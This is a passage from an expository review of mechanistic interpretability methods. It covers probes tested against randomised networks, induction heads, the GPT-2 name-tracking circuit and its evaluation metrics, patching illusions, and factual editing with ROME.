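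Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, applied the same idea to probes. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found "significant" activity, because it ran a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues compared trained networks with 100 copies whose weights they had randomised:

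- **Positive or negative film reviews, in BERT:** Every trained layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies.
- **Parts of speech, in BERT:** Only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- **Latitude and longitude of place names, in Pythia-160m:** The random copies kept the trained lookup table for words, and this table alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced that to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was clear.

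The third test is relevant to a popular claim that language models build a map of the world. Most of what the probe reads is already in the lookup table, though the last layers add something. The information is still real, because the table is also a product of training. The test shows only that the later layers don't produce most of it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary, have a similar problem. Researchers often score an entry automatically by having a language model describe what it responds to, then testing how well a model can use that description to pick out text where the entry is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs for Pythia models with random weights often scored about as well as SAEs for the trained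 models. The gap was smaller for larger models. Scores fell to nearly chance when the researchers replaced the input with noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector.

So the score mostly shows that an entry responds to something people can describe, and in a random network that something is usually a single word. Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models did differ in how widely an entry's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones, as one would expect if later layers of a trained model represent more abstract things. They recommend treating the usual scores as useful but insufficient.

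### A different dataset

A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for what they share. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date. Those from novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

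Any one of these datasets alone would have given a clear but misleading answer. To see how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for patterns in groups of ten sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of groups chosen at random. But the figure was 82% for random directions in BERT's activation space, so the result for neurons isn't good evidence that they are meaningful. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

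"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten that reach furthest in almost any direction tend to be alike. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the cluster that reaches furthest in a given direction differs between datasets. Some directions do track a property across all the text, but top examples from one dataset can't identify them.

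Changing the data has also undermined newer findings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an SAE refusal feature that researchers had found in chat-formatted text but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

### Asking another model to describe the activations

Some recent methods turn activations into sentences by feeding the activations of one language model, the target, into a second model and asking it a question about them. The second model can usually guess the answer from its own knowledge of the world and the information about the prompt in the activations, even though its answers seem to reveal much more than a probe, which detects only what it was trained to detect.

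Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods, Patchscopes and LIT, on facts such as the currency of a country. As a control, they gave the second model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the control both averaged 64%, while Patchscopes scored 38%. With a Mistral model, the control beat both methods. Good scores on these questions therefore don't show whether a method reads the target's own knowledge.

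The researchers then gave the target knowledge that the second model lacked, by training it on biographies of invented people. In the first version, the names fitted the facts, so a person's name hinted at their country. LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and retrained the target, its accuracy fell to 3%. The second model did better when they scored its answers against the original facts, so it was relying on the names. In a third version with made-up names and made-up facts, both methods scored zero on all six questions, although the target had learned the answers.

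They also tried the reverse, giving the invented facts to the second model but not to the target. LIT then gave answers that matched the invented facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, but none of that knowledge can have come from the target.

The tests used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly short factual questions, so the result may not apply to every method of describing activations in words. It does set a minimum standard for such work, which is that the description should contain something a reader could not have supplied from the prompt alone.

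### Explanations as estimates

Méloux and colleagues argue that these cases have a common structure and that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. On their account, an explanation is a simpler stand-in for the network that answers questions about it. A researcher has to choose which questions count and how often each comes up (μ), what kinds of explanation to allow (𝓔), and how to measure a wrong answer (D). The error of an explanation e is its average over the questions q:

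L(e) = average of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

For a linear probe, each question is which label goes with a given set of activations, the allowed explanations are linear classifiers, and D counts misclassifications. High accuracy therefore shows that a linear classifier can predict the labels from the activations, but not that the network computes the property.

The comparison with random networks then becomes an ordinary significance test. If the researcher analyses B randomised copies and m of them score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

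p = (1 + m) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomized copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Many methods need only modest compute for this test, because the researcher can scramble part of a network or shuffle the labels without retraining. Which copies to use depends on the rival explanation. A researcher can use fully random weights to test whether training mattered at all, or reset a few layers to test whether those layers mattered.

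Méloux and colleagues call this test a low bar, and they are more concerned about cases where several explanations fit equally well. Their smallest example has an input X, either 0 or 1, which two internal units A and B both copy. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. More data of the same kind can't distinguish them, and neither can a preference for simplicity. The researcher has to intervene on the units. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes the output 1, and so does setting B to 1 instead. Only the explanation that includes both units predicts both results. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the competing explanations.

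A realist might object that a network runs one particular algorithm, whatever the statistics. Méloux and colleagues reply that the realist still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm. This seems right, but their framework doesn't determine which questions are worth asking. Researchers can still choose μ, 𝓔 and D to favour an explanation they prefer, though the framework makes that choice visible.

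### What a failed control rules out

The dead salmon study discredited one way of analysing brain scans, but neuroscientists kept using scanners. Likewise, when an interpretability method fails a control, that rules out some uses of the method but not necessarily all of them. For example, Guided Backpropagation was one of the saliency methods that failed a 2018 test comparing maps for trained and random networks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of this test depends on the images and the task. When the paper used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, the method highlighted that object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked clearly different. The 2018 failure still means that a map can't be trusted merely because it outlines the object, but it doesn't show that the method never responds to what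 a network has learned.

The same goes for dictionaries and descriptions. Heap and colleagues showed that a high average score does not establish that SAEs have found a learned computation, but they also found, using a token measure, that SAEs pick up differences between trained and random models. Earlier work that they cite found that SAEs recovered considerably more structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues still regard verbalisation as promising, provided that researchers test it on information that only the target model contains.

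Méloux and colleagues also exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses. A list of top sentences is an easy way to get an idea about a neuron, and it does no harm if the researcher then tests the idea on other text. Méloux and colleagues are less willing to accept that a useful method needs no controls. A method can also score well on a benchmark of usefulness for reasons unrelated to the network's internals, as LIT did on the currency questions.

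## Circuits tested by intervention: induction heads and name tracking

A probe shows what a set of activations contains. To claim a circuit, researchers must also identify which components perform the computation and what each passes to the next, then test this account by changing the components. The two standard examples are induction heads and a name-tracking circuit. Induction heads continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text, and they form in transformers of very different sizes. The name-tracking circuit picks a name to finish a sentence, and researchers worked it out in a single small model.

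### How two heads continue a pattern

Elhage and colleagues found the induction-head circuit in 2021, in transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. It completes sequences of the form A B … A with B. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text, the circuit makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction after the next "Mrs".

The mechanism depends on how a head sets its attention weights. At the current position, the head computes a vector called a query. At that position and every earlier one, it computes another vector, called a key. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley slept. Mrs", which has five tokens if each word and the full stop count as one:

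1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about the token there. The residual stream at "Dursley" now also contains the fact that "Mrs" came just before.
2. In the second layer, an induction head forms its query from the current token, the second "Mrs". It forms its keys from the information that the previous-token head added. The key at "Dursley" matches, so that position gets most of the weight.
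3. The induction head copies the token at that position, which raises the logit of "Dursley".

A single layer can't do this, because a head in the first layer has no information at "Dursley" about the token before it. The rule works for any A and B, even in nonsense text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this property to identify induction heads in larger models. They gave each model a random sequence of tokens twice and picked out the heads that both attended to the token that had come next the first time and raised that token's logit.

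This test measures behaviour, so a head can pass it without using the three steps above. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another mechanism in GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, in which an earlier head copies the position of the previous "Mrs" and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

### Six arguments about in-context learning

Induction heads became famous because Olsson and colleagues argued that they might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning means that a language model predicts later tokens in a text better than early ones, and can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

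They measured in-context learning as the model's loss at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th. Loss here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A difference of 0.4 means that this probability is typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token. They studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and made six arguments:

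1. **Timing.** Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, in-context learning jumps from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stays. Induction heads form in the same window, and the change leaves a visible bump in the overall training loss. One-layer transformers develop no induction heads and very little in-context learning.
2. **A changed architecture.** The researchers let each head blend the key at position j with the one before it, so that the new key is s·k(j) + (1 − s)·k(j − 1), where training sets s between 0 and 1. One layer is then enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.
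3. **Ablation.** In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads.
4. **Abstract examples.** In the 13-billion-parameter model, a head that copies random sequences also helps with translation. When a text appears in several languages, the head attends to the earlier word whose translation comes next.
5. **Mechanism.** In small models without MLP layers, the weights themselves show how the heads copy, and copying earlier patterns should help to predict later tokens.
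6. **Extrapolation.** The measurements look alike in small and large models, so the mechanism may be the same.

The paper grades each argument by model type. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, no MLP layers | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium | Medium | Weak |
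| Ablation | Strong | Medium | None |
| Abstract examples | None | None | Plausibility only |
| Mechanism | Weak | None | None |
| Extrapolation | None | None | Analogy only |

For the weaker claim that the heads contribute something, the overall grade is strong for both kinds of small model and medium for large ones. The bold part of the thesis therefore concerned the models with the weakest evidence. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and the timing has another obvious explanation: large models have many more heads, so other combinations of heads could form in the same period of training and contribute more than the induction heads.

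### Their role in larger models

One of the 2022 results already suggested a problem with the measure. After the jump, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters had about the same in-context learning score. The large model was better at predicting tokens everywhere, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. The ability to learn a task from a few examples improves a lot with size, so a score that is about the same for both models can't be measuring that ability.

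Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured this few-shot ability directly in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task, such as giving the opposite of a word in the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, big →". To find function-vector heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for the same task, insert that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

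At first, removing induction heads also seemed to reduce few-shot accuracy. But heads that score high as one type tend to score fairly high as the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage. On the 2022 measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap was smaller in larger models.

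So the original claim is better supported for the quantity that Olsson and colleagues measured than for what most people mean by in-context learning. Induction heads may still matter for how models acquire few-shot ability. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, and many of them had started out as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the function-vector mechanism, which researchers could test by removing induction heads during training. Their other explanation, that function-vector heads combine induction with something else, fits poorly with the damage they saw when they removed function-vector heads that had low induction scores.

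In other experiments, too, the answer depended on the task. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second type of induction head that copies whole words or concepts instead of single tokens. When they ablated the ordinary type, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on synthetic sequences and found that those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance without their induction heads. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

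Reliance on induction heads also varies with architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary model with models that gain layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly. In all of them, removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary one.

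Researchers now know more about how induction heads form than about how much they contribute to a large model's behavior. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation in batch size and context length predicts when the heads appear, regardless of model size. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer and proved that its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace during training. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but still retrieves tokens by matching repeated sequences.

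### Tracing a name through GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small from input to output, rather than a general-purpose component like the induction head. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Over 100,000 such prompts, it preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other's, which makes it about 35 times as probable.

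In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Wang and colleagues proposed that the circuit finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output using path patching. This method changes only what one chosen receiver gets directly from a head, whereas ordinary activation patching changes the head's output for everything downstream. They ran the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They then computed what the receiver would get if one head's output came from the second run and the other heads kept their original values. Finally, they reran the original prompt with only the receiver's input changed. The path mattered if this reduced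 the gap between the two logits.

Three heads stood out when the final logits were the receiver. These **name movers** attend from the last word, "to", mostly to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to. The researchers computed what each one would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two **negative name movers** lower the logit of the name they attend to.

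The next receiver was the name movers' queries, which determine where they attend. This led to four **S-inhibition heads**, where S stands for the subject, John. They attend from "to" to the second "John", and their output reduces the name movers' attention to the first "John". Part of this signal concerns the name itself and part concerns its position. By patching in versions with one or both parts changed, Wang and colleagues found that the logit gap is roughly

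2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. Position thus has more than twice the effect. With both reversed, the model prefers "John" about as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The position signal comes from heads at the second "John". Three **duplicate-token heads** attend to the first "John", and four **induction heads** attend to the word after it, "went", using information from two **previous-token heads**. The circuit uses the induction heads' output in an unexpected way, to indicate where the repeated name first occurred rather than to predict that "went" comes next. The S-inhibition heads pass this position on.

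Wang and colleagues found more heads beyond these 18 when they removed all three name movers at once. The logit gap fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now copied the name, and the negative name movers became less negative. The researchers added eight of the new contributors to the circuit as **backup name movers**, for a total of 26 heads in seven classes. They suspected that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but they did not test this.

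### Three tests on a toy circuit

An explanation of a circuit that leaves out the backup heads can reproduce the model's normal behaviour perfectly and still miss part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three tests. Let M be the full model, C the proposed circuit, and K a set of components to remove, so that "C \ K" means C without K. Let F be the average logit gap after ablating every component outside a given set.

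- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K inside C.
- **Minimality:** for each component v in C, there should be some K among the other components for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

Suppose a model has three components. A adds 4 to the logit gap. B is a backup, which adds nothing while A works and 3 when A is missing. N never does anything. The full model scores 4, and the possible circuits compare as follows:

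| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Largest effect of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | A: 4 |
| A, B | 0 | 0 | A: 4, B: 3 |
| A, B, N | 0 | 0 | A: 4, B: 3, N: 0 |

All three circuits are perfectly faithful. The first fails completeness when K is A. Removing A leaves nothing in the circuit, so it scores 0, but the model still scores 3 because B takes over. When the circuit includes B, the circuit and the model both score 3 after A is removed.

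The minimality test shows why K is needed. Removing B from the second circuit changes nothing while A is present, because A still provides 4. But if A is already missing, removing B lowers the score from 3 to 0, so B belongs in the circuit. Removing N has no effect for any choice of K, so the third circuit fails. Without the minimality test, the entire model would always count as a perfect explanation of itself.

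Later papers often use the same words for different formulas. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures scores relative to a model with everything ablated, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. To measure completeness, it removes the whole circuit and checks how much of the score remains, so the ideal is 0. In the toy example, the circuit with only A would have a faithfulness of 4/4 = 1 and a completeness of 3/4. This completeness test detects the missing backup, but it covers only one removal instead of every possible one.

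### How the real circuit scored

The 26-head circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit gap, coming within 0.46 of the original 3.56. It also passed the minimality test, although some heads had an effect of only about 1% of the original gap.

Completeness was harder to establish, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But the circuit failed the strictest test, in which Wang and colleagues searched for large gaps by adding one head at a time to K. They found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

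They also tried a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers and a few minor heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so ranking explanations by faithfulness alone would have favoured it. But it was the worse explanation, because even removing heads at random showed that it was incomplete.

The circuit contains only attention heads, and the researchers left all the MLP layers running when they measured the 87%. When they removed every MLP layer after the first, the model preferred the wrong name by 1.1. The 26 heads move the information between positions, but they don't do the task alone.

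### The score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues switched heads off by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts that each contained three different names. These averages still carry information about the sentence's grammar and the fact that a name should come next. The circuit therefore explains how the model chooses between two names, but not how it determines that a name should come next.

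Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then varied the procedure for the name circuit. Faithfulness was lower when they replaced activations with those from a single other prompt rather than with an average, and higher when they cut individual connections rather than whole heads. Cutting connections at specific positions matches the original hypothesis best, yet the median faithfulness score was then well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

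The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit gaps are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit scores 100%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study averaged first, which can hide large errors on individual prompts that cancel out. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

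Whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the ablation used to test it, even when the true algorithm is known. Miller and colleagues showed this on tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler. In one of them, a connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the model, which suggests it is part of the circuit, but replacing its value with the one from another input changes nothing. When the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, three automatic search methods all found it perfectly. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers also state what they replaced and with what.

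### Changed prompts and wrong answers

If GPT-2 small relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the second mention of John. The model then wrongly preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. The prediction held, but the researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. They also hadn't worked out how the model processes these prompts. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well, which never happens on the original prompts.

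Smaller changes, such as the order of the names, also matter. Wang and colleagues treated both orders as one task, but Miller and colleagues found that the circuit was more faithful when the repeated name came first in the sentence. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reanalysed the task with sparse autoencoders and largely confirmed the roles of the heads, but also found subtle differences between the mechanisms for the two orders.

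The prompts that the model gets wrong may be the most revealing. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that the model erred on 884 of 100,000 prompts and checked whether the circuit made the same errors. They used three kinds of replacement: averages, activations from another prompt, and constants that they trained to keep the output close to the full model's.

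| Replacement | Faithfulness (1 is ideal) | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Another prompt | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Trained constant | 0.906 | About 100% | 10.0% |

When activations outside the circuit are replaced with their averages, the circuit picks the correct name on most of the prompts where GPT-2 small picks the wrong one. It is better at the task than the model it is supposed to explain. Automatically found circuits had the same weakness, including some selected for matching the model's full output.

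Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts by restoring other heads at 63 combinations of head and position. On new prompts, this raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind typically reproduced about 29% of errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%.

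Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. In a prompt about giving someone a bone, for example, the researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the information that the added heads carried from "bone" with the equivalent for "snack". Swaps like this restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors. In most of those cases, the effect ran through the S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. The object affects which name GPT-2 small chooses, but the three-step algorithm uses only the names.

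## When an intervention succeeds and the explanation is still wrong

Suppose one layer of a network has only two units, so its activation is a pair (h₁, h₂). The first unit encodes whether the subject of a sentence is plural (h₁ = 1) or singular (h₁ = −1). Later layers read only h₂, which is 0 on every input. The layer therefore doesn't affect the choice of verb, and the network must get the number of the subject in some other way.

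A researcher who doesn't know this might look for a direction that represents number and try v = (1, 1)/√2. Patching along a direction replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it. The plural activation (1, 0) has a component of 1/√2 along v, and the singular activation (−1, 0) has a component of −1/√2. To patch from plural into singular, the researcher adds the difference, √2, times v:

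(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

Now h₂ is 1, so later layers receive a signal they never get in normal operation, and the output changes. If that signal happens to favour plural verbs, the experiment looks like a success even though the network never used h₁. The direction separates singular from plural subjects, and patching along it turns singular verbs into plural ones.

The patch works because v combines two directions that have no effect when patched separately. Patching h₁ alone gives (1, 0), which has the same effect on later layers as (−1, 0). Patching h₂ alone replaces 0 with 0. Patching the whole activation also gives (1, 0), so it has no effect either. It is a warning sign when patching part of an activation has an effect but patching all of it does not.

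### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion and described h₁ as causally disconnected and h₂ as dormant. They showed that the illusion occurs in a real language model, using the name-tracking circuit in GPT-2 small, in which the S-inhibition heads send a position signal to the name movers. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups but contributes very little. It has 3,072 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from everything downstream.

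The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that carries the position signal. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They ran it on the MLP layer's neurons and on the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the two names' logits. At 100% the gap is gone, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

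| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. Every part of the stream connects to at least one later layer, so there the researchers removed the part that the name movers don't read. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on activity that can't normally reach the output, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones.

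Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream a safer place to patch than an MLP layer. Every update to a token position passes through the residual stream, so earlier components can't send the signal around the patch, as they can when the patch is in an MLP layer.

### A dispute about the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defended DAS, which several of them had helped to develop. They argued that the results are facts about how networks represent things, and that "illusion" is the wrong word.

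They also thought the effect in the MLP layer was too weak to count as a finding, because only 4.2% of the patches there made the model choose the other name, compared with 74.8% in the residual stream. The logit gap can exaggerate small changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the gap halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share one signal and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

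Another objection was that the test can reject a direction the network really uses. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated their argument with a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The third unit carries the signal, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of this direction, the output rose only to 1.8, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion. The 1.8 figure assumes that the shortened vector is not rescaled. Rescaling it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but the same is true of the misleading direction that mixes h₁ and h₂. Either way, the test can't identify the right direction in this network.

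Such a small example may not have a single right direction. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer can make the misleading direction take over the role of h₃. They argue that GPT-2 is different, because a similar change of coordinates would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream. They concede that the MLP layer could in principle contain two real signals that cancel out. But their results suggest that such a pair would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate, which they find implausible.

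The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that the patch changes the output, and Geiger co-authored both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper. The −8% seems to me hard to explain away on the narrower question of what GPT-2 does without intervention.

ㅤ

In their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the edit succeeded without revealing the natural mechanism. They add that the opposite error is possible, because backup routes like those in the name-tracking circuit can hide the effect of an ablation.

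### Editing facts where they are not stored

A similar problem arose in research on where language models store facts. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to look for the source of such answers. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for the subject ("The Space Needle").

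Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name.

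They tested this by rewriting facts, using a method they called ROME (rank-one model editing). It treats the MLP layer's output matrix W as a memory, in which a vector k that stands for the subject retrieves the vector Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers first find a vector v* that would make the model answer "Paris". They then change the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ,

where k* is the vector for the Space Needle, C describes how such vectors vary in ordinary text, and Λ is chosen so that Ŵk* = v*. The formula disturbs the other stored associations as little as possible.

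After GPT-2 XL was edited to insert false facts, it gave the new answer a higher probability than the original 100% of the time, and 96.4% of the time when the question was rephrased. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits worked best at roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood both where the model stores facts and how.

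That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, a fact with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. Across 652 facts in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

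The correlation could be weak partly because ROME succeeded almost everywhere, with an average score above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variance.

An edit at one layer may override information that the model has accumulated across many others. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism. They showed that a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as changing an MLP layer's activation along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, which cannot affect the layer's output on its own, the change lost almost all of its effect. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that had no role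 in recalling the fact.

A successful edit doesn't show that the model stores the fact at the edited location, but this doesn't refute the tracing results. Hase and colleagues still think that causal tracing shows where a model carries factual information, and tracing correctly identified the last token of the subject as a good place to edit.

### Two stricter tests

Researchers have also proposed tests that check a whole hypothesis instead of a single change. A standard example is a task in which the network sees two pairs of objects and should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm records whether the first pair matches in an intermediate variable B₁ and whether the second pair matches in another, B₂, then answers yes when B₁ = B₂. Suppose a researcher claims that one group of neurons computes B₁, another computes B₂, and the rest are irrelevant.

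Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces each activation with one from another input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The B₁ neurons get their activations from a random input whose first pair has the same relation, the B₂ neurons from an input that agrees on the second pair, and the supposedly irrelevant neurons from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the network should do as well as before, so a drop in performance means that the hypothesis left something out. The test is worse at detecting hypotheses that include too much, since a hypothesis in which every neuron is relevant leaves nothing to resample.

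Causal abstraction predicts when an intervention should change the output as well as when it shouldn't. In the input "star, star; star, moon", the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. If we replace the activations of the B₁ neurons with those from an input whose first pair doesn't match, then according to the algorithm B₁ and B₂ agree, and the network should switch to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

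Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the ideal case as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

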